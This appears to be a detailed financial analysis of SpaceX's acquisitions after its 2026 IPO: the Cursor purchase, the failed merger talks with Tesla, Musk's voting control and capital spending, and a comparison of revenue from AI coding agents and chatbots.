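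On 1 June, in the first amendment to its filing, SpaceX added a sentence that attracted much more attention than the rest: "We may issue a significant amount of equity in connection with future transactions." According to Tully, several Wall Street observers thought the wording too strong to be standard legal language. A TechCrunch report cited by the Indian broadcaster NDTV said the sentence might be a warning of major dilution, for example through a merger with Tesla.

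The sentence was true even if SpaceX had no new deal in mind, though a late addition does deserve more attention than a sentence that was there from the start. At the IPO price, buying Cursor would take about 444 million shares, and EchoStar was due another 262 million. The total of about 706 million was more than the 556 million shares SpaceX was offering to the public. Those two deals alone would have given a careful lawyer good reason to add the sentence.

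### Could anyone stop Musk?

Duprey was right that SpaceX could afford more companies like Cursor. At the valuation he used, Cursor's $60 billion price was about 2.2% of SpaceX's value, and ten such purchases would have left SpaceX's existing shareholders with about 82% of the enlarged company. The same reasoning fails for his larger candidates. On Tully's figures, a merger with Tesla would leave those shareholders with only about 55%.

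SpaceX's other shareholders would have little power to prevent either kind of deal. Musk has 82.4% of the votes, enough to decide any ordinary shareholder vote by himself. The holders of Class B shares, most of which are his, also elect just over half of the board as a separate group, and only they can remove him from it. Because one person has so much control, Nasdaq's rules do not require SpaceX to have a majority of independent directors. Suing the directors on the company's behalf is also difficult, because a shareholder or group must own at least 3% of SpaceX to do so, a stake worth about $53 billion at the IPO price.

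Normally, a founder who keeps paying for acquisitions with new shares eventually loses control. Musk is a long way from that point. After the IPO, he would have about 53.0 billion votes out of 64.3 billion. SpaceX's charter allowed it to issue roughly 28.7 billion more Class A shares, each with one vote. If it issued every one of them and Musk received none, his share of the votes would be:

53.0 billion ÷ (64.3 billion + 28.7 billion) = 57%

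Those new shares would be more than twice the number of shares in both classes combined after the IPO. Musk's share of the profits would shrink greatly, but he would still control the company. Granda therefore had good reason to see voting control as grounds for expecting deals.

Musk's position explains less about the Cursor purchase, however. Nasdaq generally requires a shareholder vote on an acquisition only when the buyer issues new shares equal to 20% or more of those it already has. The Cursor deal was far below that threshold, so a company with thousands of small shareholders could also have made it without a vote. Musk's position probably did speed up the decision by SpaceX's board.

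In a very large deal, Musk would face resistance from people he doesn't control. Cursor was a private company with a limited group of owners, but all four of Duprey's candidates are listed companies, so SpaceX would have to persuade their boards and shareholders. Even Tesla, which Musk runs, would be difficult, because he holds much less than half of its votes and would be on both sides of the negotiation. When Tesla bought SolarCity, some Tesla shareholders sued him over a similar conflict of interest, and he didn't win the case until 2023.

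### What did exercising the option reveal?

Commentators took the June announcement as new evidence of SpaceX's intentions. But backing out would have cost SpaceX $10 billion, so it would probably have bought Cursor even if it wanted no other companies.

A rough calculation shows how little an investor should have learned. Suppose that on 15 June she thought it equally likely that SpaceX was or was not planning a series of acquisitions. If it was, she put the chance of its buying Cursor at 95%. If it wasn't, she still put the chance at 85%, because of the $10 billion. After the announcement, the probability that SpaceX was planning a series is:

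(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 53%

So she should have moved from 50% to 53%. The inputs are invented, but the change will be small whenever the purchase is very likely in both cases, and Tully had already called it highly likely on 4 June. A refusal would have changed her estimate much more, cutting it to 25% on the same assumptions.

The April contract is better evidence because SpaceX had a real choice then. It could have just rented computing power to Cursor, as it did with Anthropic a few weeks later. Instead, it secured the right to buy the whole company, which suggests an interest in large acquisitions. But the option had been public since April, so anyone who had already taken it into account shouldn't have counted it again in June.

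SpaceX did make one new decision after listing, about timing. According to the prospectus, the contract gave SpaceX 30 days to exercise the option, starting seven trading days after the IPO was completed. SpaceX announced the purchase before that period began, presumably with Cursor's consent. This fits what Duprey and Granda said about speed. But SpaceX brought the decision forward by only one to six weeks, and hurrying to finish one agreed purchase is weak evidence that another is coming.

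### How often do newly listed companies buy others?

A better reason to expect acquisitions, which would apply even without Cursor, is that newly listed companies buy other companies at a "torrid pace", according to *Going public to acquire?* (Celikyurt, Sevilir and Shivdasani, 2010). Part of the explanation is that companies tend to go public in industries where mergers are common. But the newly listed companies also bought more than mature companies in the same industries. The IPO gave them cash, and they could then use their listed shares to pay for deals or raise more money. They were more often buyers than targets in takeovers.

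Celikyurt and colleagues report in a companion article that more than 30% of companies made at least one acquisition in the calendar year of their IPO, and that the typical company made about four in its first five years as a public company. Their 2006 draft of the study used a sample of IPOs from 1994 to 2004.

Four acquisitions in five years is an average of 0.4 every six months. If they came at random and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in six months would be:

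1 − e^(−0.4) = 33%

This agrees well with the "more than 30%" figure, because a company that lists on a random date has about six months of the year left. By the same method, the chance of two or more acquisitions in six months is about 6%, and the chance of three or more is below 1%. SpaceX listed in mid-June, so these averages imply a one-in-three chance that it would buy another company by the end of 2026, beyond the one it had arranged to buy before the IPO. Deals "in rapid succession" would be unusual, though not quite as rare as the formula implies, since some companies buy often and others never buy anything.

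These averages are hard to apply to SpaceX because the sample contains no company of its size. A company worth more than a trillion dollars can easily afford a small start-up, so one in three is probably too low for the chance of a purchase of any kind. It is probably much too high for another purchase on the scale of Cursor, because most companies in the sample were worth far less than $60 billion and their acquisitions were smaller still.

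The IPO also changed less for SpaceX than an IPO does for an ordinary company. Celikyurt and colleagues argue that listing helps a company make acquisitions partly because it reduces uncertainty about the value of its shares. SpaceX had already paid with its shares before it listed. It agreed to give EchoStar stock in September 2025, nine months before the IPO, and when it acquired xAI in February, Tesla's investment in xAI became a stake in SpaceX. It had also borrowed $20 billion through a bridge loan. If private companies usually put off acquisitions until they have listed shares to offer, SpaceX had fewer delayed acquisitions to make after its IPO.

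SpaceX also needed cash for other things. It spent $10.1 billion on equipment and buildings in the first quarter of 2026 alone, $7.7 billion of it on AI, so it would probably have to pay for any large acquisition in shares. The age of the sample matters here because the years from 1994 to 2004 include the dot-com boom, when many young companies could pay with very highly valued shares. SpaceX was in a similar position in the middle of June, but much less so by early August.

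## What has SpaceX bought or tried to buy since?

SpaceX exercised its option on Cursor on 16 June 2026. Between then and 7 December, it agreed to one new purchase, a set of radio licences for its mobile-phone service, and held merger talks with Tesla that failed. SpaceX's quarterly results, its other filings and coverage in Axios, CBS News, Fortune, Semafor and The Next Web show no other completed or attempted acquisitions in that period, including of AI companies.

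| Deal | First agreed or disclosed | Price and payment | Latest position | Link to AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor | April 2026, before the IPO | $60 billion in shares | Completed on 14 August | Coding agents and models |
| EchoStar's radio licences | September 2025, before the IPO | Cash and about 262 million shares | Approved by the US regulator | None directly |
| Grain Management's radio licences | October 2026 | Reportedly $8 billion, form of payment undisclosed | Agreed, subject to the regulator's approval | None directly |
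| Tesla | October 2026 | All shares, no price agreed | Talks ended, as disclosed on 7 December | Chips, robotics and AI models |

Some small purchases may be missing. A listed company only has to announce acquisitions large enough to matter to investors, and a $100 million start-up would hardly matter to investors in a company worth $1.8 trillion. Deal databases are also incomplete. Mergr's *SpaceX Mergers & Acquisitions* lists only two acquisitions, the largest being a $2.6 billion set of licences, so it leaves out both xAI and Cursor.

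### Radio licences

In early October, SpaceX agreed to buy licences in the 800-megahertz band from the investment firm Grain Management. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that SpaceX wants them to improve its Starlink Mobile phone service indoors. Low-frequency signals pass through walls better than high-frequency ones. The companies did not disclose the terms, so it is unclear whether SpaceX will pay with its newly listed shares. The Wall Street Journal put the price at $8 billion, less than a seventh of what SpaceX paid for Cursor.

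It resembles a purchase that SpaceX arranged well before the IPO. In September 2025 EchoStar agreed to sell SpaceX radio licences for about $17 billion, half in cash and half in shares, and in November EchoStar added the $2.6 billion set that Mergr lists. The US Federal Communications Commission has since approved the transfer of licences covering 65 megahertz, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). SpaceX apparently had not given EchoStar the shares by mid-October, because the Cursor purchase accounts for nearly all the growth in SpaceX's share count since late July.

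EchoStar is due a fixed number of SpaceX shares, unlike Cursor's owners, whose price was set in dollars. SpaceX and EchoStar valued those shares at roughly $11 billion when they made the agreements. At SpaceX's closing price on 30 November, the shares were worth $36 billion.

The acquisitions SpaceX agreed to before its IPO were worth far more than those it agreed to afterwards. In the nine months before listing, it agreed to buy nearly $20 billion of EchoStar licences, bought xAI in a deal that PitchBook values at $250 billion, and obtained an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion. The known new deals it agreed to in the six months after listing total about $8 billion. A successful merger with Tesla would have been much larger than all of these deals.

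### The talks with Tesla

Tesla was the largest of the four candidates Duprey named in June. On SpaceX's earnings webcast on 20 October, Musk said shareholders had asked the two companies to consider a merger. He thought it was "a good idea" but warned that anyone who treated it as certain was overstating things.

He argued that merging would let the companies work more closely on chip design, robotics and software (Rao and Hoffman, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion*). The companies were already partners in Terafab and Macrohard.

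Musk runs both companies and could not fairly negotiate for either, so each board set up a special committee, a small group of directors who are supposed to have no personal interest in the other side. Tesla had good reason to be careful because its shareholders had fought a long lawsuit over SolarCity.

Musk still had influence despite the committees. He stayed out of the discussions, but both committees knew that he liked the idea. He also kept a veto at SpaceX, which said that any deal would need approval from its committee, its board and Musk as its controlling shareholder. Tesla's side needed a recommendation from its committee and any required shareholder vote.

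Bloomberg reported on 12 November that Tesla and SpaceX were now discussing how to divide the combined company between their shareholders and how to govern it. EconoTimes' *Tesla-SpaceX Merger Talks Advance, December Announcement Possible* (2026) gives Bloomberg's valuations as about $1.5 trillion for Tesla and more than $1.9 trillion for SpaceX, or over $3.4 trillion together. According to the Bloomberg report, an agreement could come in December, but the talks might run into early 2027. *Talks on possible merger between Tesla and SpaceX make progress* (Kitson, 2026) also summarises the report.

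At the end of the month, The Wall Street Journal reported that SpaceX and Tesla might agree on an all-stock deal by the end of the year or later. Shares in both companies rose more than 3% on 30 November. EconoTimes' *SpaceX, Tesla Shares Rise on Report of Possible Year-End Agreement* (2026) noted that the companies had not yet agreed on an exchange ratio. Tesla's agenda for its annual shareholder meeting on 3 December contained no merger proposal.

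A week after that report, the companies called off the merger talks. Tesla said in a filing on 7 December that the committees had been unable to agree on terms, "including among other things, with respect to valuation" (quoted in Berkowitz, *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms*, 2026). SpaceX cited "price and other terms" in a separate filing. Both committees dissolved, and Tesla's dismissed its advisers. SpaceX said it would continue with its "stand-alone strategy and mission", according to Inquisitr's *Tesla shares fall 8.7% as Elon Musk's SpaceX merger talks end* (2026).

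Neither filing identified the other terms in dispute. Governance is a likely one, since the committees were still discussing it in November.

The talks could resume. Berkowitz suggests that the announcement may itself be part of the negotiation, and the technology analyst Dan Ives wrote on X that there was "still a chance". But if the two boards had expected to resume talks within weeks, they would have had little reason to dissolve their committees. New talks would need new committees, and probably a change in one company's share price or in what its directors would accept.

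### How many SpaceX shares for one Tesla share?

SpaceX closed at $137.92 on 30 November and Tesla at $413.73. A merger at market prices would therefore have given each Tesla shareholder three SpaceX shares for every Tesla share:

$413.73 ÷ $137.92 = 3.0

Buyers normally pay a premium over the market price to persuade a company's owners to sell. At a 20% premium, each Tesla share would have been valued at $496.48, and the exchange ratio would have been 3.6.

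In a merger this large, the ratio also decides who owns most of the combined company. On 4 December, the last trading day before the announcement, SpaceX's market capitalisation was about $1.79 trillion and Tesla's nearly $1.62 trillion. With a 20% premium, SpaceX would have issued shares worth $1.944 trillion to Tesla's owners, who would then have held:

1.944 ÷ (1.79 + 1.944) = 52% of the combined company

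Any premium above about 10% would have given Tesla's owners more than half of SpaceX. Musk would still have controlled the company through his Class B shares, but its other existing shareholders would have been left with a minority stake in a combined rocket, AI and car company.

The 20% premium would also have been worth much less to Tesla's owners than it appeared. If the merger had created no new value, the combined company would have been worth $3.41 trillion, the sum of its parts. Tesla's owners would have had 52% of that, or about $1.775 trillion, only about 10% more than they started with. They would have funded the other half of the premium themselves, because they would have owned about half of the company paying it. This effect was very small for Cursor's owners, who received about 3% of SpaceX.

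| Premium for Tesla | Offer per Tesla share | SpaceX shares per Tesla share | Tesla owners' part of the combined company | Real gain if the merger adds no value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $413.73 | 3.0 | 48% | None |
| 15% | $475.00 | 3.4 | 51% | 7% |
| 20% | $496.48 | 3.6 | 52% | 10% |
| 35% | $558.54 | 4.0 | 55% | 16% |

(The offers and exchange ratios use prices from 30 November, and the last two columns use market capitalisations from 4 December.)

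Two of these rows come from analysts. Ives thought that Tesla's price "had to be over $475 per share" and that SpaceX's board would not go that high. The brokerage CLSA had modelled a 35% premium, with four SpaceX shares for each Tesla share. Every 10 percentage points of premium meant about $160 billion of SpaceX stock, more than two and a half times the price of Cursor.

The committees may have disagreed about which Tesla share price to measure the premium from. Investors had expected a merger for months, so the market price probably already included some of the premium they hoped for. Tesla's shares opened more than 12% lower on 7 December. If the shares were worth 12% less than their 30 November price without a deal, or about $364, then $475 would have been a premium of 30% rather than 15%. SpaceX's committee could reasonably have refused to pay for a premium twice, and Tesla's committee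 could reasonably have replied that the market price was the only fair measure.

### Why Tesla's owners could hold out

Cursor's owners had agreed to the $60 billion price in April, so SpaceX only had to exercise its option in June. It had no such option to buy Tesla, and SpaceX and Tesla disclosed no binding agreement that would have made either company pay for withdrawing from a deal.

Tesla's shareholders also had less to gain from a sale. They could already sell their shares on any trading day, while Cursor's investors needed a buyer or an IPO to cash out of a private company. Cursor also needed SpaceX's computing power, and Tesla had no comparable need.

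A shareholder vote would have been another obstacle. Berkowitz puts the threshold at 40% of Tesla's shareholders but doesn't explain the figure. It would fit a requirement for a majority of the shares Musk doesn't own. If Musk owns about 20% of Tesla, half of the other 80% is 40%.

Those other shareholders had a particular reason to distrust a low price, because Musk stood to gain from it. The vote totals in SpaceX's prospectus imply that he owned about 45% of its shares after the IPO, and slightly less after the Cursor purchase. If a higher exchange ratio had moved $100 billion from SpaceX's owners to Tesla's, Musk would have gained about $20 billion through his one-fifth stake in Tesla but lost about $43 billion through his stake in SpaceX.

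Shareholders in listed companies sometimes reject an all-stock offer that their directors have accepted. In 2025 CoreWeave agreed to buy the data-centre owner Core Scientific at a fixed exchange ratio. CoreWeave's shares then fell, which reduced the value of the offer, and Core Scientific's shareholders voted it down in October. Tesla's committee had to consider whether the same could happen to any deal it recommended.

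Refusing the merger was expensive, at least at first. Tesla's shares were down 8.7% before the market opened on 7 December, according to Inquisitr, and nearly 12% that afternoon, according to Stumpf's *Tesla And SpaceX Aren't Merging After All*. A 12% fall is worth about $190 billion. SpaceX opened only 2.6% lower. That both fell suggests that some investors expected the merger to create value. If they had seen it purely as a transfer from SpaceX's owners to Tesla's, SpaceX's shares should have risen when it failed. But a 2.6% move is ordinary for SpaceX, and one morning's trading is weak evidence about a merger of this size.

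### Terafab, Intel and GlobalFoundries

SpaceX has made no announced or credibly reported bid for Intel or GlobalFoundries, the two chipmakers on Duprey's list. It has kept Intel as a partner in Terafab and continued to buy chips from Nvidia.

Musk raised the idea of Terafab at Tesla's annual meeting in November 2025, saying suppliers could not make enough chips for Tesla's cars and robots. Terafab had become a joint project of SpaceX and Tesla by the time Intel joined in April, but the partners had not settled most of the details.

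SpaceX may not easily get more than a partnership with Intel. The US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025, so a takeover would raise political as well as financial questions. GlobalFoundries would be simpler to buy in one respect, because Mubadala, an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, has long held most of its shares and could agree to a sale by itself. But GlobalFoundries doesn't make the advanced chips that SpaceX needs for AI.

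Terafab cannot relieve a shortage soon, because an advanced chip factory usually takes several years to build and equip, and more time to produce chips with few enough defects. SpaceX's near-term plans depend on Nvidia even for computing in orbit. On 1 December, EconoTimes carried a report that the two companies plan to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform in SpaceX's Starmind satellites.

The failure of the Tesla merger makes Terafab harder to run. A single company could send the chips wherever it needed them most, but SpaceX and Tesla have to agree on how to share the costs, who owns the designs and who gets the first chips when there are too few for cars, robots and data centres. Musk heads both, so shareholders of either could challenge a contract that seems to favour the other. A merger would have removed that problem, which is probably the best practical argument for one. The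 companies can also deal with it through independent directors and detailed contracts, but this would slow them down.

### Competing with CoreWeave

Duprey thought SpaceX might buy CoreWeave for its data centres. Instead, SpaceX has become a competitor of CoreWeave. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* calls SpaceX a "neocloud", the industry's term for a company whose main cloud business is renting out AI chips.

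Google followed Anthropic as a customer in June. It pays $920 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Musk says Google wants more SpaceX computing power* (Popa, 2026). That is about $8,400 per chip each month, more than twice the roughly $3,800 that Anthropic's contract implies. The difference may reflect newer chips or different services rather than a worse deal. Musk said in late November that Google wanted to rent more.

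A week after the Cursor announcement, SpaceX signed a $6.3 billion contract with Reflection AI, a start-up that develops open-source models. The contract is an agreement to supply computing infrastructure, not an acquisition (Chen, 2026, *SpaceX expands AI infrastructure business with US$6.3 billion Reflection AI deal*). Reflection AI is SpaceX's customer and remains a separate company.

SpaceX signed cloud contracts worth $14.1 billion in the second quarter, according to SiliconANGLE. The contracts had produced $1.6 billion of revenue by the end of June. One customer, which SpaceX calls "Customer B" and The Next Web believes is Anthropic, provided 19.5% of the company's total revenue that quarter.

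Meanwhile, SpaceX kept expanding its own computing capacity, from 0.4 gigawatts in mid-2025 to 1.4 gigawatts a year later and 1.7 gigawatts by the end of September. Morgan Stanley expects more than 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027, with chips, power and financing as the limits, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Spending Tops Revenue by $5 Billion* (2026). Buying CoreWeave would add data centres and customers, but it would not ease the industry-wide limits on chips or power. SpaceX would also take on CoreWeave's debts while it needs to borrow for its own construction.

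### Building with cash and debt

SpaceX had about $100 billion available at the end of June, made up of $93.5 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $6.5 billion in marketable securities, according to The Primer Desk's breakdown of its quarterly report. Most of that came from the IPO. SpaceX also raised $25 billion by selling notes, a form of bond.

On paper, this was enough to buy Cursor for cash. But it would have left SpaceX with about $40 billion, or roughly six months of capital spending at the rate it reached in the third quarter. Capital spending is money spent on long-lasting assets such as buildings, chips and rockets:

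| Quarter of 2026 | AI | Whole company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | $7.7 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Second | $15.8 billion | $18.4 billion |
| Third | $16.4 billion | $19.6 billion |
| Nine months | $39.9 billion | $48.1 billion |

At its third-quarter rate, SpaceX spends an amount equal to Cursor's price on AI equipment and buildings every eleven months. This expansion is far larger than its new acquisitions since the IPO, and SpaceX must fund it in cash, which Nvidia and data centre builders expect.

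The second-quarter figure surprised investors. It was equivalent to $73.5 billion a year, while analysts had expected $48.7 billion, Fortune (2026) reported. Condon (2026) reported in *SpaceX races toward Musk's $1 trillion dream* that Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, said to expect similar spending in each of the next two quarters. Third-quarter spending was in line with his forecast.

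SpaceX's cash and cash equivalents fell by $42 billion in the three months to the end of September, to $51.3 billion. Capital spending accounts for less than half of the drop. SpaceX may also have moved some cash into marketable securities, which the cash figure excludes, and it may have repaid debt. The drop therefore doesn't mean that the company is burning $42 billion a quarter, especially as it made a net profit of $4.4 billion in the same period.

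SpaceX will still need a lot of outside money. Melissa Otto of S&P Global, a financial data company, said in Gerut's Fortune article that analysts expect SpaceX's capital spending to grow from about $70 billion this year to $197.4 billion in 2028. They expect its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029, nearly seven times the 2025 figure. Forecasts that far ahead are guesses, but they are another reason to expect SpaceX to pay for large acquisitions in shares. A lower share price therefore limits its acquisitions more than its capital spending.

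### What its shares could buy by December

SpaceX's shares recovered from their August low but never returned to their June prices. They closed at $147.79 on 20 October, according to an Investing.com summary reposted on the forum Free Republic (SmokingJoe, 2026, *Earnings call transcript*). The third-quarter results, published that afternoon, lifted them to $157.59 in after-hours trading. AI shares fell across the market in November, and by the end of the month SpaceX was at $137.92, barely above its IPO price.

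One way to measure the effect is to ask what SpaceX could have bought by issuing new shares equal to 5% of those it had in October, or about 679 million:

| Date | SpaceX share price | Value of 679 million new shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 June | $192.46 | $131 billion |
| 5 August | $108.27 | $74 billion |
| 20 October | $147.79 | $100 billion |
| 12 November | $139.94 | $95 billion |
| 30 November | $137.92 | $94 billion |

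The fall after 20 October reduced the buying power of those shares by about $6 billion, much less than the summer slump had. For another purchase the size of Cursor, SpaceX would have needed 435 million shares instead of 406 million, which would have lowered its existing owners' stake by an extra 0.2 percentage points. No sensible board would abandon a good $60 billion acquisition over that difference.

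For a listed target, the fall in its share price relative to SpaceX's matters more. Suppose SpaceX's shares lose 7% and the target's lose 25%. At market prices, SpaceX then needs about 20% fewer shares to buy the company. A fall in AI shares can therefore make SpaceX's stock more useful for acquisitions, if the target's shares fall further than SpaceX's and its owners accept the lower price. Owners often refuse because they remember what their shares were worth a few months earlier.

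The terms of a merger between SpaceX and Tesla would depend on their relative stock prices. Tully's figures from early June imply that Tesla was worth about $1.45 trillion. If it was still worth that much on 17 June, when SpaceX's market capitalisation was $2.64 trillion, a merger without a premium would have given Tesla's owners about 35% of the combined company. By 4 December their share would have been 48%. SpaceX's stock had the most buying power relative to Tesla's in the first days after the IPO, four months before the companies disclosed their talks.

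## Do coding agents earn more than chatbots?

Coding agents were earning less than chatbots when SpaceX negotiated the $60 billion price for Cursor, although some commentators took that price as a sign that coding agents had become the bigger business. In early 2026, consumers were paying about twice as much for ChatGPT alone as customers of all kinds were paying for the leading coding products. By October, coding revenue had probably caught up, mostly because of Anthropic's growth, but the available figures are too rough to be sure.

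### The case for coding

Amanda Caswell, an AI editor, makes the boldest version of the argument in Tom's Guide's *SpaceX just spent $60 billion on Cursor*. She says ChatGPT's breakthrough in 2022 was a chat window that anyone could use, which every large AI company then copied. She argues that the most valuable tools are now moving from answering questions to completing tasks, and that Cursor is a clear example because it does part of a developer's job.

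Caswell argues that people love free chatbots, while businesses will pay for anything that saves their employees hours each week. She adds that the return on a coding assistant is "relatively easy to calculate" and that developers use the tools all day. She therefore thinks Cursor's price makes sense given "where AI companies are actually making money". But she gives no revenue figures, so the $60 billion price is both what she is explaining and her evidence for the explanation. The headline also uses the word "proves", while Caswell writes only that the deal "suggests" a move beyond chatbots.

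The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) had been just as confident in April, when SpaceX announced its option. He wrote that coding was the most important market in AI, ahead of chatbots, search and image generation, citing Cursor's growth to $2 billion of annualised revenue. Venture investors look for markets that will grow, so he may well call a market the most important before it is the largest. Tunguz also pointed out that Grok's weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, had fallen by 90% in about five months. That is good evidence that Grok was losing developers, but it has little to do with what ordinary people pay for chatbots.

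IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) makes a narrower case. Arnal Dayaratna, an analyst at the market research firm, argues that SpaceX's AI unit had spent heavily on Grok without winning over engineering teams, who choose tools they trust and that fit how they work. Cursor already had those customers. On this account, SpaceX bought a customer base it had failed to build itself, which would be sensible even if chatbots earned far more than coding agents.

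### What one takeover price can show

The $60 billion price reflects what Cursor was worth to SpaceX in particular. SpaceX wanted Cursor's data for training Grok and its access to working programmers, and it may also have wanted to keep the company away from Microsoft and OpenAI. A buyer without those motives might have offered much less. The price still shows that an informed buyer expected coding to be a very large business, because the other benefits could hardly have been worth that much in a small one.

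Four months before it exercised its option to buy Cursor, SpaceX bought xAI, the maker of Grok, in a deal that PitchBook valued at $250 billion. Caswell's reasoning would treat that price as proof that chatbots were worth four times as much as coding agents, but the deal also included xAI's data centres and social network. Cursor likewise came with more than coding revenue.

Comparing prices with revenue is fairer, and it doesn't show a premium for coding either. At the $2 billion rate that Tunguz quoted in April, SpaceX had agreed to pay 30 times Cursor's annualised revenue. Investors valued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. OpenAI said in March that it was taking in $2 billion a month, so its valuation was about 35 times revenue. Anthropic's multiple was about 20 in May, when investors valued it at $965 billion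 and its annualised revenue was $47 billion (Patience, 2026, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). OpenAI, the most dependent of the three on chatbots, had the highest multiple.

### Who earned what in early 2026

OpenAI's prospectus would be the best source for chatbot revenue, but the company filed it confidentially, and its IPO is now expected next year, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The closest thing to a breakdown is OpenAI's statement in March that businesses provided more than 40% of its $2 billion in monthly revenue. That leaves just under $1.2 billion a month from consumers, or about $14 billion a year. The figure is plausible because OpenAI reported about 50 million paying consumers in February, who would bring in $12 billion a year at $20 a month each.

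The leading coding products earned much less. Anthropic said in February that Claude Code's annualised revenue had passed $2.5 billion, double its level on 1 January, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1*. Sacra puts OpenAI's Codex at $1 billion in January and Cognition, which owns the coding products Devin and Windsurf, at $492 million in April.

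Microsoft doesn't publish revenue for GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant it launched in 2021, and Sacra's figure of $400 million is from November 2024, which is too old to use. In January 2026, Microsoft reported 4.7 million paying subscribers, on plans that cost $10 to $39 a month. If they paid an average of $19 a month, the price of the standard business plan, Copilot was earning about $1.1 billion a year.

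| Product | Month in 2026 | Annualised revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, consumers only | March | About $14 billion |
| Claude Code | February | Over $2.5 billion |
| Cursor | March | $2 billion |
| GitHub Copilot | January | About $1.1 billion (estimate) |
| Codex | January | $1 billion |
| Devin and Windsurf | April | $0.5 billion |

Chatbots were earning more than coding agents when SpaceX and Cursor agreed on a price of $60 billion. The coding products add up to about $7 billion, half of what ChatGPT earned from consumers. Some of the coding figures are a month or two older than ChatGPT's, and the market was growing very quickly. But even if Claude Code had doubled again by the end of March, the coding total would have been under $10 billion. The chatbot figure also excludes every other chatbot and the ChatGPT seats that companies pay for.

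### Cursor's three revenue figures

Published figures for Cursor's annualised revenue range from $2 billion to $4 billion, mostly because they cover different dates and define revenue differently.

The $2 billion revenue figure is the oldest. Tunguz used it in April, citing a page published on 13 March. PitchBook used the same figure to calculate that SpaceX was paying 30 times revenue.

IDC put Cursor's annualised revenue at "near $2.6 billion" on 17 June, without limiting the figure to business customers. Nordqvist's report on the completed deal put the purchase price at about 23 times Cursor's annualised revenue from businesses, and that revenue also comes to $2.6 billion. IDC's figure therefore probably excludes individual developers who pay for their own subscriptions.

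Sacra's figure of $4 billion is for June 2026 and covers all customers. Sacra dates it to 2025 in one place, but that must be a mistake, because the same sentence gives $1.2 billion for the end of that year. Sacra's calculation that SpaceX paid 15 times revenue confirms the June 2026 date. If Sacra and Nordqvist are both right, businesses provided about 65% of Cursor's revenue and individuals provided the remaining $1.4 billion.

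Sacra estimates that Cursor's revenue grew 40-fold in about eighteen months, from $100 million at the end of 2024 to $4 billion. It doubled from $2 billion in the last three months of that period, which is surprisingly fast for a company that was supposed to be losing customers to Claude Code. Cursor is private, so the $4 billion is less certain than an audited figure.

Annualised revenue also overstates what a fast-growing company has sold. If Cursor's annualised revenue grew at a steady percentage rate from $1.2 billion at New Year to $4 billion in mid-June, the company sold a little over $1 billion of software in those five and a half months. Anthropic calculates its annualised revenue by multiplying the last 28 days of usage charges by 13 and adding 12 times a month's subscriptions, according to a Reuters Breakingviews report that Willison (2026) quotes. One busy month can raise that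 figure a lot.

### Did coding catch up by the autumn?

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $80 billion at the end of October 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Its prospectus has been public since 26 October. Sacra's summary of the amended version of 2 November divides revenue by how customers pay and gives no figure for coding. In the first nine months of 2026, usage charges brought in $26.3 billion (79%) and subscriptions $6.9 billion (21%).

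The split between usage-based and subscription revenue is a poor substitute for a split between agents and chatbots. A retailer that builds a customer-service chatbot on Claude pays for usage, while a programmer who uses Claude Code all day may have a subscription.

A rough estimate is possible with older data. In its Economic Index of September 2025, Anthropic found that computer and mathematical tasks, most of them coding, made up 44% of the traffic from companies that build on its models and 36% of conversations in its own app. Applying those shares to October's revenue gives:

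| Part of Anthropic's business | Calculation | Annualised revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 44% of usage charges and 36% of subscriptions | $34 billion |
| Other usage by businesses | 56% of usage charges | $35 billion |
| Other subscriptions | 64% of subscriptions | $11 billion |

The coding figure is probably too low, because coding agents process much more text than chatbots and customers pay by the amount processed. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Rolfes called Claude Code the biggest catalyst of Anthropic's growth.

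Adding Codex, Copilot and Cognition at their early-2026 levels brings coding to about $36 billion. This total excludes Cursor because much of what its customers pay goes to Anthropic. Claude's non-coding subscriptions bring in about $11 billion, so ChatGPT's consumer revenue would have to reach $25 billion, nearly 80% more than in March, for chatbots to match coding. ChatGPT's audience grew much more slowly than that, from about 900 million weekly users in February to just over 1 billion in August. But Google's Gemini and ChatGPT's office customers would add an unknown amount to the chatbot total. Coding may well have been ahead by October, but this estimate is too rough to confirm it.

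Caswell's claim about businesses was better supported. About 11,900 customers provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September, an average of $2.2 million each. The other 40 million or so customers paid about $230 each.

### One subscription, two products

A $20 Claude subscription covers both the chatbot and Claude Code, and ChatGPT plans include Codex. If a subscriber uses Claude's chatbot to plan a holiday and Claude Code to repair her website, Anthropic receives one payment, and any division of it between the two products is arbitrary. Some of Codex's $1 billion may therefore also be counted in ChatGPT's $14 billion.

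Personal agents launched since September make the distinction even less clear, because they carry out tasks for people who never write code. That month, Anthropic began merging its chatbot with Cowork, an agent for office work, so users can start with a question and hand over a long task in the same conversation (Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). This fits Caswell's prediction that the chat window would become a "command center", but it undermines her headline, because the chatbot is absorbing the agent rather than being replaced by it.

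Adding companies' revenues together also counts some spending twice. If a developer pays Cursor $20 and Cursor pays Anthropic $15 for the model, the two companies report $35 of revenue from $20 of customer spending. Patience notes that Anthropic also counts the share that cloud companies keep when they resell Claude. Those resellers handled 48% of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO* (Lorica, 2026).

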